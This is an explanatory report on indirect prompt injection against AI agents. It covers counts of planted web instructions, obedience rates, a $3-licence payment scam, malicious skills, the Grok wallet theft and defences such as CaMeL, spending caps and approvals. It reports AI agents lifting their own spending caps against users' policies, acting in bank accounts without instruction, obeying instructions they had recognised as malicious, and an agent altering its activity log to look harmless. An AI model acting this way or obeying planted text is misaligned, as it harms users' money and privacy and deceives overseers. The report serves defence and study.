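Someone who buys stolen access to a model still has to find a way into each victim's accounts. An agent that already works for the victim can often get into those accounts, which gives outsiders a reason to hijack it. They usually do this by getting the agent to treat their words as instructions.

### How text becomes an order

Most software keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes. An email program can display a message asking for a password without trying to supply one. But a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of every page the agent opens as one stream of text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) explains that applications built this way cannot reliably keep instructions and data apart. The model has to work out from wording and context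 which sentences to obey.

A user might ask an agent to compare three hotels. The agent opens each hotel's website, and the scaffolding adds the text to what the model reads before choosing its next step. If one page includes an instruction for AI systems to recommend that hotel over the others, the model may treat it as part of its task. The hotel doesn't need access to the user's computer or the model, and the user may never see the instruction.

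Hijacking an agent while it works for someone else is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the agent, as a customer does in a company's chat window. Indirect injection may work even when the user hasn't typed anything, according to *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). For example, an agent that sorts incoming email by itself reads whatever strangers send.

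Developers have trained newer models to resist planted instructions, with some success. But Gavish, who works on AI security at Google, warns that engineers will have to keep working on the problem. One difficulty is that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. Someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide. A rule against following instructions on any web page would make the agent useless for that job.

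### What a hijacked agent is worth

The most an attacker can gain depends on what the agent is allowed to do, according to Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Sewani considers a browser assistant that can only summarise pages low-risk, but an agent that can send emails, run commands or make payments a "high-impact target".

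The agent's permissions raise V in the profit formula, and each attempt costs almost nothing, because an attacker pays once to put up a page and every agent that visits it is another attempt. Herley would class this as a scalable attack, like spam. It can be profitable even if very few agents follow the page's instructions, as long as enough of those that do can spend money or reveal something valuable.

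Google used similar reasoning in April 2026 to predict that such attacks would increase. Attackers had seen them as exotic and difficult, and AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably even after being hijacked. Better agents can carry out these actions reliably, and attackers can use their own agents to attempt attacks with less effort.

Agents are gaining authority over money, sometimes without anyone's formal approval. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several banks who said that agents were acting independently of their users' instructions. The agents may have misjudged what their users wanted, so these reports don't show that anyone hijacked them. But the reports do suggest that an attacker who can steer an agent may now be able to reach a bank account through it.

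A spending cap should limit the damage, but only if the agent can't change it. In a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models bypassed the users' policies and lifted their spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). No user lost money in the test.

### A count of planted instructions

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed public count of instructions planted on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, then checked whether the text was addressed to an AI system or only discussed such instructions, as tutorials and news articles do.

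The search found 12,075 genuine instructions on 9,676 pages. The team found about 3,300 more through Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387.

In the Common Crawl sample, about one page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction, and all of these pages were on just 285 hosts. The rates were higher for some kinds of site that people might well send an agent to, such as job listings and shops, so agents may encounter planted instructions more often than they would by browsing at random. The count is a minimum because it leaves out instructions that use unfamiliar wording or appear inside images. It probably also misses many that are in languages other than English, on pages behind a login, or on sites that show them only to agents.

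Site owners placed 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample on their own sites, addressing AI systems that visited. Another 18% were in material that people had posted on someone else's platform, such as job advertisements, and under 2% were in comments and similar contributions.

### Why people plant them

The team inferred each author's aim from the wording. Some instructions had more than one aim, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

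| Apparent aim | Instructions | Share of all 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 10% |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

Few of these people look like thieves. An author who wants to detect bots may ask any AI system filling in a form to give itself away in its answer. Those concerned with reputation include businesses that want AI search tools to recommend them, and job applicants who hope to impress screening software. (The team found 48 instructions of this last kind.)

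Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but many of the disruptive instructions were aimed at scrapers, programs that collect text from websites in bulk. A site owner who feeds nonsense to a scraper may regard it as self-defence. Only 157 instructions were meant to make a system run a command, such as deleting a database.

Planted instructions, even defensive ones, can harm people who have done nothing wrong. An agent reading a page for one person may get the same nonsense as a scraper copying the whole site, and a shopper whose agent obeys a planted recommendation may buy a worse product. The 15,387 planted instructions are not all attempted crimes, so the motives of the people who planted them still matter when interpreting the total.

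People were planting instructions in web pages well before personal agents such as Muse and Dots appeared. Of the pages the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction.

### How often models obeyed

To find out whether the instructions worked, the team took 100 different ones, each from a real page, and asked 13 models to summarise those pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 tests. A person then checked whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

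The models obeyed in 81 tests, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open-weight models, 1.2% for large ones, and 0.6% for medium-sized ones and for closed models. It was highest, at 8% (about 24 of 300 tests), when small models read pages as plain text. Plain text lacks the formatting that could help a model tell that a sentence isn't part of the article.

In some tests, the models appeared to resist the attack only because they failed to do the task. The most complete format produced very long inputs, and the models gave an error in about a quarter of those tests. Closed models pointed out the planted text in 25% of tests and small models in 5%, but in six tests a model recognised the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

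These rates don't transfer directly to agents, because the models only wrote summaries, had no tools, and mostly faced instructions that asked for something trivial. A model might refuse to make a payment more readily than it would refuse to output random numbers. But an agent reads many pages during a long task, so it may encounter planted instructions more than once. At a rate of 0.6%, 1,000 visits would yield about six successes, which could be worthwhile for an attacker who asks for money, though harmless if the instruction asks for nonsense.

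### Instructions with criminal aims

Google ran its own search for malicious instructions in Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. Gemini sorted the candidates, and people checked the results. The number of malicious instructions rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

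Most of what Google found was crude, and much of it seemed to be pranks or experiments. A few people tried to steal data, but used less sophisticated methods than researchers had already shown in public. Some tried to get an assistant to delete its user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined its own monitoring data in March 2026 and found a more harmful mix of instructions. Attempts to make an AI system produce irrelevant output were still the largest group, at 28.6%, but 14.2% of instructions called for destroying data and 6.2% for unauthorised transactions. A security company's monitoring probably picks up more suspicious sites than a general archive does. Unit 42 also rates severity by the author's intent, so it calls an instruction to delete a database "critical" even if no agent would obey it.

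In one case with an obvious commercial motive, a page selling "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it as an advertisement. A single wrong approval could expose a large number of buyers to the scam, so it could be worth far more to the scammer than hijacking one shopper's agent. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working against an ad checker in actual use.

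In April, Forcepoint published ten examples of its own. One gave complete directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and others asked for an API key or the deletion of files. Another told the AI system to credit a particular person and recommend his consulting services. Sewani argued that whoever wrote the PayPal example meant it for immediate use, because it included an exact amount and steps. This is weak evidence, since a prankster could include the same details. Unit 42 had described a $5,000 PayPal instruction a month earlier, and the two companies may well have found the same one, so adding their findings together could count it twice.

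Investigators are also unsure how organised the people writing these instructions are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint nevertheless took the reuse of wording across several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all instructions, but no evidence of coordination. People who want to annoy a scraper can copy a well-known phrase from one another without being in contact.

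### A $3 licence

The clearest sign of organisation comes from a payment scam described by the security company Zscaler. *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) covered it in early July 2026. The scammers built a website for fake Python software and worked to get it to the top of search results. A coding agent looking for help there would read that it had to buy a $3 developer licence to clear an error.

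Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* links the site to ten code repositories from the same source, each of which leads to a similar website. One of those websites is a blog about running, where Unit 42 had already seen an attempt to make agents buy $45 shoes. The same operator was apparently trying different products and prices, which looks more like a business than a prank.

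Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: two of Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler had set no spending limit because it wanted to measure the most an attacker could get.

If visiting agents were spread evenly over those 26 models, the scammers would make about 46 cents per visit on average and need almost 2,200 visits to take in $1,000. Real agents aren't spread evenly, and many can't pay for anything. The low price may still make sense, since an owner who would notice a missing $5,000 might overlook $3.

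The payments in Zscaler's sandbox tests show that some models are vulnerable, but they don't demonstrate the "measurable real-world impact" that Zscaler claims. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, so that money may have come from earlier scams. Even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had made it, because the site also offered the licence to human visitors.

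Zscaler's second case was a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake as genuine, each under a different set of conditions. None accepted it when they could compare it with the official site.

### Malicious add-ons

An add-on is already part of an agent because the owner chose to install it, whereas a planted web page has to mislead the agent during a visit. The most common kind of add-on is a skill, a small component that lets an agent do an additional task. Public repositories offer many skills for download.

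The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills for its report on the first half of 2026. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number ESET considered suspicious grew from around 10,000 to over 25,000 in that period, and the number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000, or roughly one skill in 300. That rate is much higher than the one Khodayari and colleagues found for planted instructions on web pages, though the two studies counted different things.

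The increase is hard to interpret without knowing how many skills the repositories held at the start. If the total also grew fivefold, the risk of picking a malicious one didn't change. ESET may also have become better at spotting malicious skills.

Distributors can profit from malicious skills in more than one way. Some put a skill in a public repository and hope ordinary users will install it. The skill may then steal data, download malware, override the user's instructions or quietly change how the agent behaves. Stolen credentials are easy to sell, as the trade in AI access shows. Other distributors openly offer malicious tools to attackers. ESET's 3,000 malicious skills include both those meant to trick users and those offered to attackers.

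The suspicious group is even more mixed. It includes thousands of tools that aren't malicious but that a criminal could easily adapt. Security testing tools are a typical example. One set, advertised for testing a company's defences, could also steal credentials and give its user lasting, high-level access to a system.

Criminals have long distributed malicious browser extensions and phone apps in the same way. ESET thinks agents make the risk greater because they handle sensitive data, make purchases and carry out many steps on their own. A distributor can benefit from a single installation for as long as the owner uses the skill, whereas a web page usually gets one chance per visit. But the distributor first has to persuade someone to install the skill. Palmer gives no figures for downloads or victims, so the number of malicious skills is weak evidence of how much harm they have done.

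### Customers who want a concession

Companies increasingly let agents answer customers and decide on refunds, rebookings and disputed bills. A customer who persuades such an agent to grant a refund against company policy has made it act against its operator's interests, as an outsider could by planting instructions in a web page. The customer needs no technical skill or hidden text because the company lets customers write to the agent directly.

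Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested how easily customers can get a company's agent to give them something they aren't entitled to. The benchmark has 100 scripted customer messages across ten kinds of business. Five models, each playing the company's agent, wrote one reply to every message. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it gave in. Zhang counted a score of 4 or 5 as a success for the customer.

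Customers' success rate depended most on the type of business. They succeeded 56% of the time with the airline's agent and 28% with the hotel's. They succeeded roughly 13% to 17% of the time with the agents of the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline, and 6% or less with those of the healthcare portal and the second-hand marketplace. If the messages were spread evenly across the businesses, each figure is based on only ten scripts, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere.

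Models differed too, after an adjustment for the type of business and the scorer:

| Model playing the company's agent | Estimated success rate for the customer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% |

All of these models are now old, but GPT-5 was manipulated more than twice as often as GPT-4o, its less capable predecessor. A model that is better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow an attacker's, so a company can't assume that upgrading to a better model will make its agent harder to manipulate.

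The benchmark measures only what agents say. The agents had no tools, so none of them issued a refund, and a real company's software might block a refund that the agent had agreed to. Zhang also looked only at the first reply, while a real customer can argue, rephrase the request or come back the next day. GPT-5 and Claude scored replies, including some from their own models, which could have biased the comparison.

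Zhang did not test human staff, who also give in to persistent or dishonest customers, so a rate of 56% doesn't show that an agent is easier to fool than the person it replaced. An agent could still cost the company more, because a message that works can spread online and work again for everyone who copies it. Human employees vary more and may warn one another.

At a 15% success rate, a customer who tries for a $200 credit gains $30 on average for a few minutes' effort. The main deterrent is that the company usually knows who the customer is and can cancel the credit or close the account. But it may hesitate when the customer simply asked for a refund and the agent agreed, because the line between hard bargaining and manipulation is unclear. Zhang warns that repeated exceptions can shift costs to others and make monitoring more expensive.

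### Confirmed losses

A planted instruction causes a loss only if an agent reads it, obeys it and has the authority to carry it out. The web studies count planted instructions, and tests such as Zscaler's show that some models would obey them, but neither establishes that anyone has suffered a loss.

In May 2026, an attacker used a message on X to get Grok, xAI's chatbot, to authorise a transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet. A service called Bankr had created the wallet for Grok automatically, and Bankr's agent, Bankrbot, carried out the transfer. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, puts the loss at 3 billion DRB tokens, then worth $150,000 to $200,000.

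BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr had recovered about 80% of the funds and that the rest was in dispute, which leaves roughly $30,000 to $40,000. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's account on X, which any stranger could address in public, controlled it entirely.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* attributes the theft to the system around the model. The chatbot was doing its ordinary job when it answered a stranger's message, and the harm came from software that accepted the answer as permission to move money. On this account, the theft is good evidence of what can happen when one agent acts on another's output without checking it, though it is poor evidence of how often agents follow planted text.

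In another confirmed loss, GTG-50020 used planted instructions to steal API keys from an AI company's sandbox. The victim's business was running AI, and Grok's wallet was an unusual experiment, so neither case shows an ordinary consumer losing money through a hijacked personal agent.

The reports from autumn 2026 make it easier to imagine someone stealing money by hijacking an agent, but they don't document a case. Bonk's sources described agents acting on their own in bank accounts, and the Cornell Tech and Yale researchers moved money only in tests.

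Confirmed losses might lag behind the danger for several reasons. The web studies used pages collected between October 2025 and February 2026, before Meta and OpenAI gave millions of people agents that can shop. Few of the agents that read those pages could have paid anyone. A victim may also miss a $3 charge or assume that the agent made an honest mistake. A company that grants an improper refund may record it as good customer service.

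Researchers can also see public web pages far more easily than private messages. An attacker who wants one executive's files would do better to send an email or share a document than to use a web page that the executive's agent may never visit. Mandiant's staff have made a client's agent leak private data in an authorised test. A scan of the public web wouldn't detect criminals doing the same.

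## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Suppose someone asks a shopping agent to buy a kettle for at most $60. One shop it visits has planted instructions on its page for AI systems to also buy a $200 gift card and send the shop the code. If 10,000 such agents visit and 1% obey, the shop takes $20,000.

The companies that build and run these agents can make them less likely to obey an attacker's instructions, which lowers p in the profit formula. They can also limit what an agent that obeys can give away, which lowers V. Reducing the share of agents that obey to 0.1% would cut the shop's takings to $2,000. A $60 spending limit would cut them to at most $6,000, and both measures together would cut them to at most $600.

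### Training and filters

Developers train models on examples of planted instructions and reward them for continuing with the user's task. They also add filters, which are separate programs that check what the agent reads for text that looks like an order. Training and filters make a hijack less likely to succeed, but they don't reduce how much money a hijacked agent can spend.

Early tests made these defences look stronger than they were. Researchers usually tested new defences against the fixed attacks that came with AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, but real attackers can change an attack that fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, some against planted instructions and some against users seeking forbidden answers. They got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the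 time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. One simple defence reminds the model which text to trust, and another repeats the user's request after the page. As few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks beat these two defences, compared with over 95% of the adapted attacks.

*AutoDojo* (2026) retested ten defences with an adaptive attacker that was cheap to run. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack let through 28% of the adapted ones. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks can make agents easier to hijack, and that a bigger collection may only repeat the same attack.

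Some researchers now state this limit openly. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a new training method, makes claims only about fixed attacks. The paper also reports tests with an attacker that adapts, but in most cases that attacker never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence for the defence, since a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak.

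The newest models are much harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and 3.2% of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, later built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an attacker given 15 tries on this benchmark succeeded against the model 1.0% of the time. The success rate was 9.2% against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most others.

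Those attacks were also fixed in advance. Anthropic also reports a test in which an adapting attacker got 200 tries at each of 40 coding tasks. The attacker hijacked Fable 5.1 at least once on 31 of them. Filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them reduced this to 18 of the 40.

Claude Sonnet 5 did far better, with attacks succeeding on only seven tasks without the filters. The main reason for the difference is that a safeguard against malicious hacking requests from users had made the Fable 5.1 agent more vulnerable to outsiders. The safeguard had passed 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked.

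Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an even harder test in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). In its 100 scenarios, the attacker wanted a random, harmless action unrelated to the user's task, so a model couldn't protect itself just by recognising harm. This is a good test for a shopping agent, because a purchase looks like part of its job even when the user didn't ask for it.

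The attackers were teams of AI agents with up to 320 tries per scenario. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted them in 66% of scenarios, while three open-weight models did so in 1%. Argon had resisted every time when the attackers ran on older Gemini models and had 150 tries, but its resistance rate fell to 87% when the attackers ran on Argon. A defence that works now may therefore fail against attackers using newer models. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's defences outside the model, so a finished product should do better.

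Laboratory attackers also have advantages that real ones often lack. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and risks detection with every attempt. These obstacles matter less when the target is a mass-market shopping agent, because attackers can sign up for it themselves. A dishonest shop also doesn't need to hijack any particular visitor.

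### Whether developers expect to solve the problem

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, OpenAI compared planted instructions to scams and said the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but was optimistic that finding and fixing weaknesses quickly could keep reducing the risk. Six months later, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, also called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded in November 2026 that the problem was still "quite far from solved" and that developers shouldn't rely on training alone.

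Claude Opus 5 offers the best reason for optimism. Without safeguards, planted instructions hijacked it in 3.7% of Anthropic's browser tests, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. With safeguards, The Decoder reports, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. That is impressive, but a true success rate of about 2% could still produce this result by chance, and real attackers may use harder attacks than the tests did.

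Progress has also been uneven. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was at 29.7% in the same browser tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes Anthropic for disclosing Mythos 5's weaker resistance "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and says that OpenAI's documents have similar problems. The developer of the kettle-buying agent has to assume that it will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions.

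### Separating the user's orders from the page

A more ambitious defence prevents the model that reads the page from choosing which instructions the agent follows. In a design called CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, such as collecting kettle prices from several shops and buying the cheapest kettle under $60. A second model reads the pages, but it has no tools and can only return the details the plan calls for. Ordinary software runs the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from.

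The planted instruction to buy a gift card can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads it. This lowers the chance of a successful hijack without relying on a model to recognise one. However, separating instructions from content doesn't stop the shop from lying about its kettle, which is ordinary fraud. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) draws the line at what the author of a text has the authority to decide. A seller may set the price of its own goods but not decide what the customer buys.

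Wang and colleagues tested eight defences by adding planted instructions to three existing benchmarks of useful work. They produced 183 attacks on 107 tasks, and a language model revised each attack up to 12 times. The benchmark closest to personal shopping has an agent run errands across simulated consumer apps:

| Defence | Successful hijacks | Score on ordinary tasks | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
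| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 1.0× |
| Marking which text to trust | 25.0% | 80.4% | 1.09× |
| Repeating the user's request | 20.8% | 73.6% | 1.13× |
| Filters (three tested) | 35.4% to 41.7% | 65.1% to 78.0% | 1.04× to 1.67× |
| Rules that adjust during the task (DRIFT) | 22.9% | 70.5% | 1.82× |
| Separating orders from content (CaMeL) | 0.0% | 33.7% | 2.31× |

The eighth defence, a specially trained model, let through 2.1% of attacks but scored only 22.9% on ordinary tasks. It was built on a different underlying model from the others, so its results aren't directly comparable with theirs.

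CaMeL stopped every attack but cut the agent's usefulness by more than half. On command-line tasks, it again stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. A fixed plan probably works poorly when the next step depends on what the agent finds, for example if the cheapest kettle is sold out. CaMeL's perfect security score may overstate how secure it is, because Wang and colleagues had trouble delivering some of the planted text to it. The main results all come from one inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Stronger models resisted better, but attackers still hijacked each of them more than 20% of the time.

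Attacks that changed something the agent was going to do anyway succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. The dishonest shop would probably find it easier to get the agent to buy an overpriced kettle than a gift card.

### Narrow permissions and spending limits

Restricting an agent's permissions limits what an attacker can gain by hijacking it. The kettle-buying agent needs to read shops' pages and make one payment. It doesn't need to read the user's email, change the delivery address or buy gift cards. If software outside the model blocks those actions, a shop that hijacks the agent gains nothing when the agent attempts them.

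*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system that checks each action against a policy. Progent cut the average hijack rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and one handwritten attack adapted to the defence did no better than the standard attack. This is encouraging, but a single handwritten attack is a much weaker test than the hundreds of attempts in the Google DeepMind study.

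Agents protected by Progent completed 28.5% of office tasks, down from 56.3%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The attacks on those tasks had never worked even without Progent, so the agents completed about half as many tasks for no measured gain in security. A similar loss was easier to justify on workplace messaging tasks, where 58% of attacks had succeeded without Progent.

A few well-chosen prohibitions may reduce an agent's usefulness much less. *LivePI* (2026) put a policy check in front of an agent that could reach cryptocurrency wallets, email and private files. With seven custom rules, such as one restricting access to wallet credentials, no attack in the test succeeded, and the agent worked almost as well as before on a separate set of 123 tasks. But the researchers knew which resources the test attacks would target. Someone writing rules for a real agent has to guess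 which resources need protection, and a rule that protects a wallet may not stop the agent from being tricked into a bad purchase.

Spending limits are easier to write because they don't depend on predicting the attack. Visa's tools for agent payments let consumers set a cap in advance, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog. The payment company or bank has to enforce the cap, because most models in the Cornell Tech and Yale test lifted their own caps. There also has to be a limit on total spending, not just on each purchase, or the agent could buy several small gift cards instead of a large one.

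A spending cap doesn't stop thefts below the limit. A $60 cap wouldn't stop the scammers who asked coding agents to buy a $3 licence. A stricter version ties the payment to one shop and one amount. The shop with the planted text could then collect no more than the agreed price, and only if the agent had chosen to buy its kettle.

### Asking the user first

The agent's software can show the user the order and wait for approval before paying, which lowers the chance that a hijack ends in a payment. A user who asked for a kettle would probably refuse a $200 gift card. They would be less likely to notice that the kettle costs $12 more than it does elsewhere, because they expect to be asked to approve a kettle.

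Repeated approval requests make people careless. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day, its user sees 7,300 requests a year, of which perhaps two or three come from a hijack. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 20 hours a year, so most people will soon approve them out of habit. An agent that asks only about new payees, unusual amounts and irreversible actions might ask once a week, and its user would have more reason to read the request.

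If a hijacked agent writes the request itself, it may describe the gift card as a delivery charge, so ordinary software should fill in the payee and the amount directly from the order.

Approving a tool once gives much weaker protection than approving each use. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a malicious add-on got an agent to send out a user's WhatsApp history. The agent used a messaging tool that the user had already approved, so nothing prompted the user to object.

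Developers are handing some of these decisions to software. Anthropic's Claude Code now defaults to a mode that combines filters on incoming text with a second program that blocks dangerous-looking actions. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both. If each missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. In practice, they may miss some of the same attacks, because an action that looks like part of the task can get past either one.

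### Records and reversals

Reversible payments reduce what an attacker can gain by hijacking an agent. A card issuer may be able to recover the price of goods that never arrive, but whoever holds a gift card code can spend it within minutes. An agent that can pay only by reversible methods is a less attractive target, even if it is just as easy to hijack. A short delay before unusual payments would also help by giving someone time to cancel them, and few purchases are too urgent to wait an hour.

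A useful record includes the user's request, the text the agent read, the action it took and any approval. With all four, an investigator can tell whether the user changed their mind, the agent made a mistake or the shop planted an instruction, which a receipt alone can't show. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record, because an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise altered the record of its earlier activity to look harmless.

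Tracing raises the expected penalty, qS in the profit formula, only if it leads to someone the authorities can reach. A registered shop with a bank account has more to fear from good records than an anonymous seller abroad. Complete records also contain many details of the user's private life, so keeping them gives thieves another reason to break in.

### Identifying agents to shops and payment networks

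Shops can't easily tell a customer's agent from a criminal's bot. Visa's *From bot to buyer* reports that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25% in six months, and 40% in the United States. But blocking all automated visitors would turn away customers. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that AI-driven traffic to American shopping sites grew over 4,700% in a year, though from a low base. Visa is using these figures to promote its own solution.

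Visa and Mastercard both use Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs each request to a website with a secret key. The website checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but not create them. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that each signature is valid only for a limited time and that nobody can resend a copied request. A shop can confirm that a registered agent is visiting, see whether it intends to browse or to pay, and connect it to a customer. VentureBeat reports that agents using Visa's protocol also tell shops what they intend to do and supply payment details.

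This makes the agent less convenient for fraud, because a shop can recognise a customer whose agent has already made five false refund claims. But a thief who takes over someone's account may still get valid signatures, which would point to the victim.

The schemes help much less when an agent has been hijacked. A signature proves which agent sent an order, but not whether the user wanted it. The kettle-buying agent's signature would be as valid on the request for the gift card as on the one for the kettle. The signature also doesn't show whether the shop is honest.

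Evidence of what the user originally wanted could help more. Mastercard says its credentials let the parties to a sale verify the consumer's identity and intent. If the user had approved "one kettle, at most $60" before the agent opened any page, the payment network could refuse a gift card because it doesn't match. This would limit the gain from a hijack, as long as the statement of intent comes from the user. If the agent writes that statement after reading the shop's page, it may describe what the shop wants instead of what the user wants.

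These systems are still new. Mastercard's chief executive said in October 2025 that its network had carried its first agent transaction that quarter, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Google developed a competing standard with Coinbase and more than 60 other partners, and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards (PayHuddle). A shop that accepts only one scheme will treat other companies' legitimate agents as unknown visitors.

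### The commercial case for broad access

An agent with access to more accounts can do more for its user, but OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that becoming more helpful also makes its browser agent "a higher-value target". Customers immediately notice when an agent refuses a purchase or asks for an extra confirmation, but they don't see the hijacks that these limits prevent.

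Strong defences can also cost more than the losses they prevent. Suppose a company earns 80 cents in commission on a kettle and spends 10 cents running the model. A defence that needs 15 times as many model calls would raise the model cost to about $1.50, so the company would lose money on every sale. If one purchase in 10,000 ends in a hijack and a cap limits each loss to $60, the average loss is at most 0.6 cents per purchase. The company would do better to keep the cap and compensate victims than to pay for the defence.

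That calculation works for an agent that can only shop. If the agent can also read its user's email and open work files, a single hijack could expose years of private messages, and a spending limit wouldn't prevent that. A company could give the shopping job to a separate agent with no access to anything else, but its product would then be less convenient. For example, the agent couldn't search old emails to find out which kettle the user bought last time.

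## How common misuse is and how much agents add

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many attacks use agents, so companies can't tell whether a defence against them is worth its cost. AI developers count the accounts they ban, while security companies count breaches and copies of attack tools. Each count covers a different part of the problem, and none was designed to measure the total.

### A year of banned accounts

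Anthropic has published the most detailed count. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques sorted into 14 broad aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. The median account used AI for 16 techniques.

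Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks, and few used it to move through a network they had already breached:

| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising malicious code or data | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% |

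About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, so most of these people had an agent available. But the table doesn't show how many used an agent to carry out an attack, because it counts people who had Claude write code for a technique together with people who had Claude perform it. Someone who asked for a program to copy files from a victim's computer could be counted in the third row even if they never attacked anyone.

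### The risk score

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact.

Security teams often multiply such factors, because an attack with no chance of success carries no risk. Guru and colleagues add them instead. If each of the three factors were worth up to 10 points, an account with 8 for threat profile, 8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact would score 0 by multiplying but 16 out of 30 by adding. Adding lets Anthropic notice someone who has built working malware but not yet used it. However, a high score doesn't show that anyone was harmed or that an attack was likely to succeed.

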